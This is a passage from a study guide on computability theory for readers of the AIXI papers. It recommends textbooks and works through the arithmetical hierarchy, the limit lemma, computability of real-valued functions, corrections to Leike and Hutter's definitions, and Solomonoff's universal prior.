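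Weber's 203-page *Computability Theory* (2012) covers the arithmetical hierarchy and, in its later chapters, the limit lemma. Hunacek finds it more accessible to undergraduates than its competitors, with the possible exception of Cutland, though he says he looked at the others only quickly. He also considers it valuable for self-study. Its main weakness for someone working alone is the lack of solutions. Solutions make up about a third of Douglas Bridges's *Computability: A Mathematical Sketchbook*, which Hunacek counts against it as a class text but thinks may help someone studying alone.

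Rogers covers the basics in chapters 1 to 5, many-one reduction in chapter 7 and the recursion theorem in chapter 11. Chapters 1, 2, 5, 7 and 11 make a better selection than chapters 1 to 5 and 11, which leave out many-one reduction. A reader who has met the s-m-n theorem can follow the proof in chapter 11. Smith calls the opening chapters "action-packed" and excellent, but warns that the book becomes advanced quite quickly.

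Soare's *Turing Computability* covers the same ground in its first two chapters, on pages 3 to 50. According to the contents list at the bookseller Lehmanns, the s-m-n theorem is in section 1.5, undecidability in 1.6, the recursion theorem in 2.2 and complete sets in 2.4. These sections, the opening definitions and section 2.1 on c.e. sets come to about thirty pages. Readers can skip the sections on Lachlan games and the Friedberg splitting theorem. Smith found the book densely written and much less attractive than Barry Cooper's *Computability Theory* (2003), which he recommends at about the level of Cutland. A Zentralblatt MATH reviewer, quoted by Cooper's publisher, notes that Cooper's book has an informal style and plenty of exercises.

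Nies's *Computability and Randomness* moves the fastest of these books. Section 1.1 covers partial computable functions, c.e. sets and program numbers, and section 1.2 already covers many-one and Turing reducibility. The book is good for revision or as a source of solved exercises, but it is a poor first introduction. The background chapter in Hutter and colleagues has little room for practice with reductions because it also has to cover the mathematics, probability and information theory for the whole book.

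The books also differ in how often they appeal to Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. In a proof, "by Church's thesis" usually means "this procedure is clear enough that I will not write out the program". The proof of the recursion theorem above uses the thesis this way to introduce program m. Rogers argues like this almost from the start, while Cutland first builds explicit programs and turns to the thesis in chapter 3. An experienced programmer can accept the informal style early, because most of the omitted programs would be routine to write. The risk is accepting a step that no program can perform, such as "if program e never halts, print 0". Readers who cannot yet spot such a step should write out more programs in full before moving to Rogers or Soare.

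| Book | Parts to read first | Pace | Missing from the six ideas | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman, third edition | Chapters 8–9 | Slow | s-m-n theorem, recursion theorem | Some, online |
| Sipser, third edition | Chapters 3–5, section 6.1 | Slow | s-m-n theorem by name | Selected |
| Cutland | Chapters 1–7, 9 and 11 | Moderate | None | None |
| Weber | Chapters 3–6 | Moderate, informal | — | None |
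| Rogers | Chapters 1, 2, 5, 7 and 11 | Fast | None | None |
| Soare 2016 | Sections 1.1–1.6, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4 | Fast, dense | None | None |
| Nies | Sections 1.1–1.2 | Very fast | None | At the back |

Exercises matter more than the choice between two adequate books. Hutter warns on his page that reading websites or short articles is no substitute for working through a textbook and doing a fair number of its exercises. Smith suggests concentrating on the exercises that look interesting, but he also advises skimming them all, because some authors put important results there. Readers who need to check their answers can use the free lecture notes *Computability, Unsolvability, Randomness*, which include solutions to all their exercises. The notes cover the s-m-n theorem under the name "Parametrization Theorem". Smith cautions that lecture notes in general tend to be too terse for self-study,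 so they are better used alongside a book.

### Which book suits which reader

A machine learning researcher who programs well but has never taken a course on computation should start with Sipser and then read Weber, which supplies the notation and continues into the hierarchy. If the budget allows only one book, Weber is the better choice.

Someone who took such a course years ago probably remembers the halting problem but has forgotten, or never saw, the recursion theorem. Reading section 6.1 of Sipser and then sections 1.1 and 1.2 of Nies should be enough, and the reader can check their work against the solutions at the back of Nies.

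Mathematicians who are comfortable with abstract proofs can begin with Cutland, or with Cooper if they prefer a newer book that goes further. Those who like terse writing can go directly to Soare's thirty pages.

A reader trained in logic can start with Rogers, provided that chapter 7 is on the list and the word "recursive" causes no trouble.

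## Learning the arithmetical hierarchy and carrying it over to real-valued functions

Two theorems connect the quantifiers of the arithmetical hierarchy to machines. Post's theorem matches each extra quantifier with a stronger oracle. The limit lemma identifies the Δ2 sets with those that a program can decide by guessing, if it may revise each guess finitely many times. Logic books teach both theorems for sets of whole numbers, but the agent papers classify probabilities and expected rewards, which are real numbers. The usual way of carrying the hierarchy over to real numbers fails when a real number equals the fraction it is compared with.

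### From a definition to a class

One classifies a set by writing its definition with quantifiers in front of a computable relation, then simplifying. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same type merge, and negation swaps "there exists" and "for all". Quantifiers with a fixed bound can move inwards. For example, "for every i below m there is a k with R(i, k)" means the same as "there is a list k₀, …, kₘ₋₁ with R(i, kᵢ) for every i below m", and one number can encode the list.

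In the 2015 paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter start from a computable relation, as here. Their journal article and Leike's thesis start from a quantifier-free formula of arithmetic, and add that one can also think of it as a computable relation. The computable relation is the better starting point. A quantifier-free formula only compares polynomials, and a program can bound the roots of a polynomial in one unknown, so with one number per quantifier, "there exists k" would define only computable sets.

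We showed in the opening section that Fin, the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs, is Σ2. This gives an upper bound on its difficulty. For the lower bound, we reduce an arbitrary Σ2 set B to Fin.

1. Since B is Σ2, x is in B exactly when there is an a such that S(x, a, b) holds for all b, where S is a computable relation.
2. Let h(x) be the program that, on input y, takes a = 0, 1, …, y in turn and searches for a b that makes S(x, a, b) false. It halts once it has found one for each a.
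3. If x is in B, the search never ends for some a, so h(x) runs forever on every input from that a upwards. It halts on finitely many inputs.
4. If x is not in B, every search ends and h(x) halts on every input.

By the s-m-n theorem, h is computable, so Fin is Σ2-complete. Tot, the set of programs that halt on every input, is Π2-complete because h(x) is in Tot exactly when x is not in B.

Two further examples make good practice. The set of pairs of programs that compute the same function is Π2, because for every input and number of steps, if either program has stopped by then, there is a step by which the other has stopped with the same answer. The set of programs that halt on all but finitely many inputs is Σ3, because there exists a bound such that for every larger input there exists a halting time.

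### Post's theorem

Post's theorem states that, for n ≥ 2, a set is Σn exactly when a machine with an oracle for a Σn−1-complete set can list it. For example, a set is Σ2 exactly when a machine with an oracle for the halting set can list it.

Suppose A is Σ2, so there is a decidable relation R such that x is in A exactly when some a satisfies R(x, a, b) for all b. For fixed x and a, consider the program that searches for a b that makes R(x, a, b) false. A machine with the halting oracle can decide whether this search ever stops, so it can list A by trying all pairs (x, a) and printing x whenever the search never stops.

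Now suppose a machine with the halting oracle lists A. Then x is in A exactly when there is a record of a finite computation that prints x, and the finitely many oracle answers in the record are right. A "yes" answer is right if the program in question halts, which is a "there exists" statement. A "no" answer is right if the program never halts, which is a "for all" statement. So x is in A exactly when there exist a record and halting times for the programs with "yes" answers such that, for every s, no program with a "no" answer halts within s steps. This is a Σ2 definition. For larger n the argument is the same with the stronger oracle.

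It follows that a set is Δn exactly when a machine with the same oracle can decide it, because the machine can list both the set and its complement. It also follows that Fin is not Δ2. The halting problem for machines with a halting oracle is Σ2 by Post's theorem, so it reduces to Fin. If a machine with a halting oracle could decide Fin, it could also decide that problem, which the opening section showed is impossible.

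### The limit lemma

By Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma, a set A is computable from the halting set exactly when there is a computable function g(x, s), with values 0 and 1, that eventually settles, as s increases, on 1 for each x in A and on 0 for each x not in A.

Given such a g, a machine with the halting oracle checks, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether the guess for x ever changes after stage t. This is a halting question, because a program that searches for a later change halts exactly when there is one. Since the guesses settle, the oracle eventually answers no, and the guess at that stage is right.

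In the other direction, suppose machine M decides A with the halting oracle. Let Kₛ be the set of programs numbered up to s that halt within s steps. Let g(x, s) be M's output on x after s steps with Kₛ as the oracle, or 0 if M has not finished. With the true halting oracle, M makes only finitely many queries on x. Kₛ answers all of them correctly once s is large enough, so g(x, s) is correct for all large enough s.

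Together with Post's theorem, this shows that the limit computable sets are the Δ2 sets. Every limit computable set A is Δ2 because its membership condition can be written in both Σ2 and Π2 form. Since the guesses settle, x is in A exactly when there is a t such that every later guess is 1 (Σ2), or equivalently when, for every t, some later guess is 1 (Π2).

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable because such a function has an anytime algorithm. You can stop the program at any moment and use its current guess. If a function is above this level of the arithmetical hierarchy, no ordinary program's guesses converge to it.

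### Where to learn the theorems

| Book | Where | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Chapter 14, after chapter 9 and the start of 13 | Practice in manipulating quantifiers |
| Soare 1987 | Chapters III and IV | Learning both theorems, in the older terms |
| Soare 2016 | Chapters 3 and 4 | Learning both theorems |
| Nies | Section 1.4 | Looking up the papers' definitions |
| Downey and Hirschfeldt | The hierarchy sections of chapter 2 | Revision before reading about randomness |

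Soare is the best choice for most readers. Both of his books treat Turing reducibility before the hierarchy, as the proofs above require, and go on to classify sets such as Fin. Rogers explains more slowly and thoroughly how to find a formula's class, a skill the agent papers assume. The limit lemma is not one of the main theorems of his chapter 14, so readers who choose Rogers need another book for it. Readers who bought Weber on the previous section's advice already have a gentler account of both theorems.

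Section 1.4 of Nies matches the agent papers most closely, since it is the section Leike and Hutter cite. It is compact and suits a reader who has already seen the proofs. Chapter 2 of Downey and Hirschfeldt is also a survey for people who mostly know the material, and there is no reason to buy such a large book for that chapter.

The books usually define the oracles as repeated jumps of the empty set. The jump of a set is the halting problem for machines with that set as their oracle, so the first jump of the empty set is the halting set. The n-th jump is Σn-complete, so "c.e. in the (n−1)-th jump" is equivalent to the condition in the agent papers.

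### Two ways to classify a function

The papers classify two sorts of function. A policy gives an action for each history, so its values are discrete, and one can classify the set of pairs (h, a) where a is the action taken after h. If this set is Σn, it is also Δn, because the agent does not take action a if and only if it takes one of the others, which is again a Σn condition. Leike and Hutter prove this as a lemma for finite sets of actions.

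An expected reward is a real number, so no finite object represents its exact value. The papers deal with this in two ways.

- **By pairs.** Leike and Hutter call f Δn-computable if the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q is Δn, where q is a fraction. They use the names "computable" for Δ1-computable and "limit computable" for Δ2-computable, and define Σn-computable and Πn-computable in the same way.
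- **Directly.** Wyeth and colleagues call f estimable if there is a computable φ with |f(x) − φ(x, k)| < 1/k for every k, and limit computable if there is a computable φ such that φ(x, k) converges to f(x) as k grows.

Both definitions give the same lower semicomputable functions because of the link to c.e. sets of pairs described in the opening section. Every estimable function is lower semicomputable. Wyeth and colleagues show this by taking the maximum of φ(x, j) − 1/j over j ≤ k, which never decreases as k grows and never exceeds f(x).

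Any function that meets the definition by pairs also meets the direct one. Suppose the set of pairs with f(x) > q is Δ2 and, for simplicity, that f(x) lies between 0 and 1. A machine with the halting oracle can compute each binary digit of f(x) by comparing f(x) with suitable fractions. By the limit lemma, a program without the oracle can guess these digits so that each guess eventually stops changing. Once the first i digits have settled, the number built from the guesses is within 2^(−i) of f(x), so this number converges to f(x).

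### Where the definitions differ

The converse fails. Let A be a Σ2-complete set, such as Fin, with x in A exactly when there is an a such that R(x, a, b) holds for all b. Let f(x) = 2^(−a) for the least such a, and f(x) = 0 if no such a exists.

A program can guess f(x) in stages. At stage k it looks for the least a up to k for which R(x, a, b) holds for every b up to k. It guesses 2^(−a) if it finds one and 2^(−k−1) otherwise. If x is in A, the program eventually rules out every a below the least one for which R(x, a, b) holds for all b, so after some stage its guess is always f(x). If x is not in A, it eventually rules out every a, and the guesses fall to 0. The guesses converge in both cases, so f is limit computable in the direct sense.

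For example, let A be Fin, where R(x, a, b) holds if program x does not halt within b steps on any input from a to a + b. Suppose that x halts on input 0 after 3 steps, on input 2 after 10 steps, on input 5 after 40 steps, and on nothing else. The guess is 1 before stage 3, 1/2 from stage 3, 1/8 from stage 10, and 1/64 from stage 40 on. If x halts on every input, the guesses approach 0 but never reach it.

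But f(x) > 0 exactly when x is in A, so the pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q and q = 0 form a Σ2-complete set. This set is not Δ2, so f is not limit computable in Leike and Hutter's sense. The failure occurs only at q = 0. For any positive q, a machine with the halting oracle can decide whether f(x) > q by checking the finitely many a with 2^(−a) > q.

A simpler function shows the same problem one level down. Let f(x) = 2^(−t) if program x halts after exactly t steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running x for k steps gives f(x) to within 2^(−k), so f is estimable. But f(x) > 0 exactly when x halts, so no program can decide the set of pairs (x, q), with q rational, for which f(x) > q.

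The guesses for the Σ2 example never rise, so a program approximates f from above. Leike and Hutter list these functions, called upper semicomputable, as those for which "f(x) > q" is Π1 and "f(x) < q" is Σ1. In this example, "f(x) < q" is Σ1, but "f(x) > q" is as hard as any Σ2 set. The table compares Leike and Hutter's classes with those that hold for every function that has the property in the direct sense.

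| Direct property of f | "f(x) > q" is always | "f(x) < q" is always | Leike and Hutter's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower semicomputable | Σ1 | Σ2 | Σ1 and Π1 |
| Upper semicomputable | Σ2 | Σ1 | Π1 and Σ1 |
| Estimable | Σ1 | Σ1 | Δ1 and Δ1 |
| Limit computable | Σ2 | Σ2 | Δ2 and Δ2 |

If f(x) is never rational, "f(x) < q" is the negation of "f(x) > q" and the two sets of classes agree. Otherwise, the second and third columns are the ones to use. A function is limit computable in the direct sense exactly when "f(x) < q" and "f(x) > q" are both Σ2, and estimable exactly when both are Σ1.

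The definition by pairs also allows two Δ2-computable functions to have a difference that is not Δ2-computable. If f is the function from the Σ2 example, then 1 − f is lower semicomputable and so Δ2-computable by pairs, as is the constant function 1. Subtracting 1 − f from 1 gives f, which is not Δ2-computable by pairs. Leike and Hutter's lemma that differences of Δn-computable functions are Δn-computable is therefore false under their own definition, though it is true under the direct one.

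### An environment that shows the difference

One could suspect that only artificial functions have this problem. But the expected reward in one of the environments AIXI considers has it too.

The environment first encodes a program number x by showing x ones and then a zero, with no reward. Let h be the number of inputs on which program x halts, possibly infinite, and let D = 1/2 − 2^(−h−2), with D = 1/2 if h is infinite. The environment shows x ones and a zero with probability 2^(−x−1) · D. With probability 2^(−x−1) · 1/4, it shows the same sequence and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it ends. The agent's actions have no effect.

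This environment is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, since a program can approach D from below by counting the inputs on which x has halted so far. After the zero, the agent's expected reward, scaled so that the maximum is 1, is 1/4 divided by D. This is 1 if h = 0, 2/3 if h = 1, 4/7 if h = 2, and so on. It is above 1/2 for every finite h and exactly 1/2 if h is infinite. So the expected reward exceeds 1/2 exactly when x is in Fin, and no machine with the halting oracle can decide membership in Fin.

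Leike and Hutter state that the optimal value is Δ2-computable in every lower semicomputable environment. This environment is a counterexample under their definition, but the statement is true in the direct sense, because the value is a quotient of two numbers that a program approximates from below, and the quotient of the approximations converges to the value.

### Which results survive

The 2015 paper, the journal article and the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* all define the classes by pairs with the strict inequality f(x) > q. One table heading in the thesis appears to use f(x) ≥ q, which would give different classes, so the definition is the safer guide. A footnote in the journal article adds that the results also hold for a "slightly different definition of computability" and cites Manlio Valenti's 2016 master's thesis, but doesn't state that definition. The Australian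 National University's record of Leike and Hutter's journal article dates its print publication to March 2018, so reference lists may give either 2017 or 2018.

A reader can repair the definition by calling f Δn-computable when "f(x) > q" and "f(x) < q" are both Σn. This gives the estimable functions for n = 1 and the limit computable functions for n = 2, both in the direct sense. With this definition, the results below hold, though some of the printed proofs need a small change.

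| Result in the journal article | Number in the thesis | Does the proof handle f(x) = q? | With the repaired definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic preserves the level (Lemma 2) | 6.2 | Mostly, since it uses converging guesses | Holds |
| Solomonoff's conditional prior is limit computable (Theorem 11 ii) | 6.3 b | The accompanying formula does not | Holds |
| The prior restricted to endless outputs is Π2-computable (Theorem 11 v) | 6.3 e | No | Holds with ≥ for > |
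| The restricted prior need not be limit computable (Theorem 12) | 6.4 | Yes | Holds under both definitions |
| An optimal policy is at most one level above the value (Theorem 17) | 6.9 | Yes | Holds |
| Some ε-optimal policy is at the level of the value (Theorem 20) | 6.11 | No | Holds with a new proof |
| The older value function is Π2-computable (Lemma 28) | Section 6.4 | No | Holds with ≥ for > |

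To show that f(x) > g(y) is a Σn condition, the journal article restates it as the existence of a rational number q with g(y) < q and q ≤ f(x). The second inequality should be strict, as it is in the thesis, because q ≤ f(x) is in general only Πn.

Leike and Hutter write M(xy | x) for the conditional prior, the probability that y comes next after x. They give a "for all, there exists" formula and a "there exists, for all" formula for M(xy | x) > q and present them as equivalent, but the first fails when y is the empty string and q = 1. The probability is then exactly 1, so it does not exceed q. The first formula requires only that, for every m, some approximation of M(x) is larger than the m-th one, which is true as long as the approximations keep rising. The second formula is correct in this case. The quotient of the approximations still converges to M(xy | x), so the prior is limit computable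 in the direct sense.

The proofs about the restricted prior and the older value function contain the same mistake. Infinitely many terms above q do not show that the limit is above q. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all above 0, but their limit is 0. The 2015 proof about expected reward, which an earlier section used as an example of merging quantifiers, has this fault in its first step. In the journal version, Leike and Hutter work with "less than" instead, and thank Valenti for pointing out a problem in the proof. But the mirror-image case remains, where the terms rise towards q without reaching it.

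The limit is below q exactly when there is a fraction r below q such that all terms from some point on are at most r. Choosing r adds only a "there exists" at the front of the formula, so "the limit is below q" is Σ2 and "the limit is at least q" is Π2. In the older value function, q is also multiplied by a factor that a program can only approximate from below, but the same argument works with r below one of the approximations to the product.

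**Nearly optimal policies.** The proof of Theorem 20 treats the set of fractions within ε/2 of an action's value as Δn by definition. With the repaired definition, the set is only Σn, because a fraction may lie exactly on the boundary. The proof can avoid this set. For n = 2, a machine with the halting oracle can estimate the value of every action to any required precision and choose the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties in a fixed order. By the limit lemma, the resulting policy is limit computable.

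The tolerance should shrink over time, for example to ε/2^(t+2) at step t. Leike and Hutter use the same tolerance at every step, but the agent's losses can then add up to more than ε.

The lower bound in Theorem 12 needs no change. It shows that no computable guesses converge to the restricted prior for one particular universal machine, so that prior fails the direct definition of limit computability. It also fails the definition by pairs, which is stricter. A proof that a function meets the direct definition does not show that it meets the stricter one, so proofs of upper bounds need more care.

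### A book for the missing part

Klaus Weihrauch's *Computable Analysis* (2000) fills the gap. It starts from the fact that a program receives a real number only as a sequence of approximations, so what the program can do depends on what the sequence guarantees. Approximations with a known error correspond to estimable functions, and approximations from below to lower semicomputable ones. The book also explains why no program can decide whether two real numbers are equal, even when it can compute both to any precision, which causes the difficulty with ties between actions. Its general framework is the "type two theory of effectivity", which Wyeth and colleagues mention when they note that almost all real numbers are not computable.

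Only the early material on representing real numbers is needed, up to the comparison of approximations from below, from above and with a known error. The rest is mostly about functions that also take real numbers as inputs, and about operations such as integration. It is unnecessary here because the agent papers only use functions from strings or histories to real numbers. For the higher levels, Xizhong Zheng and Weihrauch's article *The Arithmetical Hierarchy of Real Numbers* (2001) is closer to the agent papers than any of the eight books. Downey and Hirschfeldt cover single real numbers that a program can approximate from below, called "left-c.e. reals", which readers will meet if they go on to study randomness.

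## Learning semimeasures and universal prediction

Semimeasures are the lower semicomputable functions that matter most for universal agents. Of the eight books, Li and Vitányi's covers them most fully, but most of it is about other topics.

### What to read in Li and Vitányi

The section numbers below again follow the third edition of Li and Vitányi, and a second-hand copy is good enough. The fourth edition adds theorems about randomness and applications such as sorting, but the agent papers use none of them.

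| Sections | Subject | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 1.7.1–1.7.3 | Probability on infinite sequences; semicomputable functions | Read |
| 1.11.1–1.11.2 | Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality | Read |
| 2.1 | Plain complexity and why the choice of universal machine costs only a constant | Read, then leave chapter 2 |
| 3.1, 3.7 | Prefix complexity and how far a program can approximate it | Read, except 3.7.1 |
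| 4.1, 4.2, 4.3.1–4.3.4 | Measures; semimeasures on separate outcomes; the coding theorem | Read |
| 4.5.1–4.5.3 | Semimeasures on strings, Solomonoff's prior, normalisation | Work through every proof |
| 5.2.1–5.2.3 | Solomonoff's prediction theorem | Read |

The contents list marks subsection 4.5.3 and every later subsection of 4.5 with an asterisk. Subsection 4.5.3 is still worth reading because the papers use normalisation, but readers can skip the later ones, which relate complexity to randomness. They can also skip the rest of chapter 5, on learning theory and minimum description length; chapter 6, which uses incompressible strings to prove facts about sorting and graphs; chapter 7, on limited computing time and memory; and chapter 8, on physics and information distance. The exception is section 7.5 on universal search, which helps with the time-bounded version of AIXI in *Universal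 Artificial Intelligence*.

### Listing the semimeasures and mixing them

A program can describe a lower semicomputable function ν by listing pairs (x, q) with ν(x) > q. Most programs list pairs that fit no semimeasure, and no program can filter them all out. The solution is to modify the programs so that the pairs they list do fit one.

1. Run program e for t steps. For each string x of length at most t, let g(x) be the largest fraction that the program has listed with x so far, or 0 if there is no positive one.
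2. Work back from the longest strings to the empty string, letting c(x) be the larger of g(x) and c(x0) + c(x1). For strings longer than t, c is 0.
3. If c is at most 1 on the empty string, use c as the t-th approximation to νₑ. Otherwise keep the previous approximation forever.

The approximations never decrease and each is a semimeasure, so νₑ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure for every program e. If program e describes a semimeasure ν, then c(x) never exceeds ν(x), because ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1). Step 3 then never freezes the approximations, and they converge to ν. So the list ν₁, ν₂, … contains exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

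For example, suppose a program lists ("0", 0.5) and ("1", 0.3). The repair gives the empty string the value 0.8. If the program then lists ("00", 0.8), c would rise to 0.8 on "0" and to 1.1 on the empty string, so the repair keeps the earlier values.

Li and Vitányi reach the same list through machines. Their Theorem 4.5.2 (page 301 in the third edition) identifies the lower semicomputable semimeasures with the output distributions of monotone machines that read fair coin tosses, and a program can easily number these machines. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) makes a small correction. Every output begins with the empty string, so a machine always gives that string probability 1, while a semimeasure may give it less. The theorem holds for all other strings. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that machines can also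 produce every lower semicomputable semimeasure from any other computable source of random input, provided the source gives no single infinite sequence positive probability.

Now let ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−i) νᵢ(x), with i running from 1. The sum of the first t terms, using the t-th approximation to each νᵢ(x), rises to ξ(x) as t grows, so ξ is lower semicomputable. It is also a semimeasure, because the inequality holds for each term, and is therefore itself one of the νᵢ. Keeping only the i-th term gives ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−i) νᵢ(x), which is the dominance property.

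Other positive weights work as long as a program can approximate them from below and they sum to at most 1. The usual choice is 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i and marks its own end. A program can search for shorter and shorter programs that print i, which approximates K(i) from above and therefore the weight from below.

### A computable measure and an incomputable mixture

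A lower semicomputable measure is always estimable. The probabilities of all strings of length n sum to exactly 1, so a program can raise its lower bounds for those strings until their total exceeds 1 − ε. Each bound is then within ε of the true value, because the bounds together fall short by less than ε. For example, if the bounds for the four strings of length two are 0.24, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30, they total 0.99, so each is at most 0.01 too low. This method fails for a semimeasure because the true total is unknown.

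The mixture ξ is not estimable. If it were, a program could also estimate the probabilities ξ(x0)/ξ(x) and ξ(x1)/ξ(x) of the next bit, since ξ(x) is never 0. The program could then build a sequence z by estimating both to within 0.1 at each step and appending the bit with the lower estimate. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the true probability of the chosen bit is at most 0.6, and ξ gives the first t bits of z probability at most 0.6^t. But z is computable, so the measure that gives z probability 1 is on the list with some weight w, and ξ must give every initial part of z at least w. This is a contradiction, because 0.6^t eventually falls below w. If w is 2^(−20), that happens at the 28th bit.

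Leike and Hutter give a shorter version, in which the program tests whether the probability of a 1 exceeds one half. Estimates of the probability cannot always show whether it does, so the margin of 0.1 is worth keeping.

These two arguments also imply that ξ is not a measure, since otherwise it would be estimable. Nor can any program list exactly the computable measures along with estimates of their values. The weighted sum of such a list would be estimable and would dominate every computable measure, which the construction of z rules out.

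*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) explains why the theory mixes lower semicomputable semimeasures and not a larger class. Hutter compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures to determine, for every pair, whether some member of one class dominates all members of the other, and he reduces the 49 cases to four. No limit computable semimeasure dominates all limit computable measures, and the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest of the seven classes that any limit computable function dominates. A mixture over a larger class would exist, but no program could compute approximations that converge to it.

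### Three meanings of "universal prior"

Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine prints an output beginning with x when it reads fair coin tosses. Levin's version is the universal mixture. Textbooks often treat the two as interchangeable because each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Some authors use "universal" for any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others.

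Wood and colleagues prove the stronger result that the two constructions define the same functions, except for the value on the empty string. A universal machine reads a code word for some machine Tᵢ and then behaves like Tᵢ on the rest of its input. If the code word has ℓᵢ bits, coin tosses produce it with probability 2^(−ℓᵢ), so M is the mixture of the machines' output distributions with those weights. Conversely, given a mixture's weights, one can build a universal machine whose code words match them. A weight of 5/8, for example, needs one code word of length 1 and another of length 3.

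Dominance alone is a weaker property than being a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues show that M loses some probability after every string x, and that the lost fraction is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), where n is the length of x. This happens because a short program can make the universal machine imitate another program and stop after n bits. Suppose we halve a dominating semimeasure on every string of two or more bits and assign "0" and "1" exactly one half each. The result still dominates every semimeasure the original did, with the constants halved, but it loses nothing at the first bit and so cannot be a universal mixture. This difference does not affect the prediction theorem, whose proof uses only dominance. It does matter for theorems about a particular M and for some of Hutter's prize problems, where he lists the definitions separately.

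### The prediction bound for a weight of 2^(−20)

Suppose a computable measure μ generates the data, and the mixture gives μ weight w.

1. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w for every string x, so the logarithm of this ratio is at most ln(1/w), and so is its average over strings drawn from μ.
2. Each probability is a product of conditional probabilities, one per bit, so the logarithm splits into one term per bit. A further term, ln(1/ξ(empty string)), is not negative and can go.
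3. Given the bits so far, the average of the term for the next bit is a relative entropy. By Pinsker's inequality it is at least 2d², where d is the difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to a 0.
4. The expected sum of d² over all steps, however many there are, is therefore at most ½ ln(1/w).

For w = 2^(−20), the bound is ½ × 20 × 0.693, or about 6.93. On average, the mixture's prediction is therefore off by 0.5 or more on at most 27.7 steps, by 0.1 or more on at most 693, and by 0.01 or more on at most about 69,300. The theorem does not determine when these steps occur, and they need not all come early.

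The bound improves if the data are a single computable sequence. The product of the probabilities that ξ gives to the actual bits never falls below 2^(−20). Each step at which ξ gives the actual bit probability one half or less at least halves that product, so there can be at most 20 such steps.

For example, a mixture of two hypotheses might give "all zeros" weight 2^(−20) and "fair coin" weight ½. If the data are all zeros, the odds of the coin against "all zeros" after n steps are 2^(19−n) to 1. The mixture predicts a 0 with probability close to one half for about the first fifteen steps, 0.75 after 19 zeros, 0.985 after 24 and 0.9995 after 29. The squared errors add up to about 4.5, fairly close to the upper bound of 6.93.

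Hutter's article gives the bound as ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The number 20 therefore depends on the universal machine. If translating from one machine to another takes 1,000 bits, the weight may fall to 2^(−1020) and the bound rise to about 353. That bound is still finite, but it could be too large to guarantee good predictions on a short data set. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the dependence with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a prior probability of one half, and a code with one symbol for each item gives it one third.

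Leike and Hutter also quote a theorem of Hutter's that bounds wrong predictions instead of squared differences. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors on average, Solomonoff's makes E + O(√E). All these results hold on average or with probability one. Prediction on each individual random sequence is harder and belongs with the books on randomness.

### How far Solomonoff's prior is from computable

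The papers use four versions of the prior, which are easy to mix up. For example, if a machine prints zeros forever with probability ½, prints a single 1 and stops with probability ¼, and prints nothing with probability ¼, the unnormalised prior gives "0" the value ½ and "1" the value ¼. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the values at every step so that no probability is lost, giving ⅔ and ⅓. The restricted prior counts only outputs that go on forever, so its values are ½ and 0. The fourth version divides these by their total, giving 1 and 0.

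The table gives Leike and Hutter's results for the same four versions of M. The conditional column is about P(y | x) = P(xy)/P(x).

| Version | Values at "0" and "1" in the example | Complexity of P(x) | Complexity of the conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | ½, ¼ | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| M, normalised | ⅔, ⅓ | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| Restricted prior | ½, 0 | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 |
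| Restricted prior, normalised | 1, 0 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 |

As corrected in the previous section, Δ2 means that some program's guesses converge to the value, and the Π2 entry should say "at least q" instead of "greater than q". Leike and Hutter prove the lower bounds in the last two rows for universal machines they construct for the purpose. Their proof does not show whether the bounds hold for every universal machine.

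Two entries in the first two rows follow from the proofs above. Normalised M is a measure, so it would be estimable if a program could approximate it from below, and the program that builds z rules that out. M gives the empty string probability 1, so the conditional after the empty string is M itself. If the conditional were upper semicomputable, M would therefore be estimable, which it is not.

Proving that the conditional is not lower semicomputable takes more work. The theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on selected bits provides a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet M's probabilities for the repeats do not converge to 1. If the conditional were lower semicomputable, then so would be the semimeasure ν that uses M's own probabilities for the odd bits and gives probability 1 to each repeat. M would therefore dominate ν, so M(x)/ν(x) would stay above some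 positive constant along the sequence. But this ratio is the product of M's probabilities for the repeats, and infinitely many of them are below some fixed number less than 1, so it tends to 0, a contradiction. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* still lists the prediction of selected bits as open problem 2.9, but Hutter's web page for the book now marks it as solved.

For the restricted prior, take the set Tot of programs that halt on every input, which is Π2 and not Δ2. Let pₙ print n + 1 ones and a zero, then run program n on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another 0 each time it halts. It prints forever exactly when n is in Tot. Now build a universal machine with three kinds of code word:

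- n + 1 ones followed by a zero, for running pₙ;
- 00, for behaving like an ordinary universal machine;
- 01, for doing the same with every output bit flipped.

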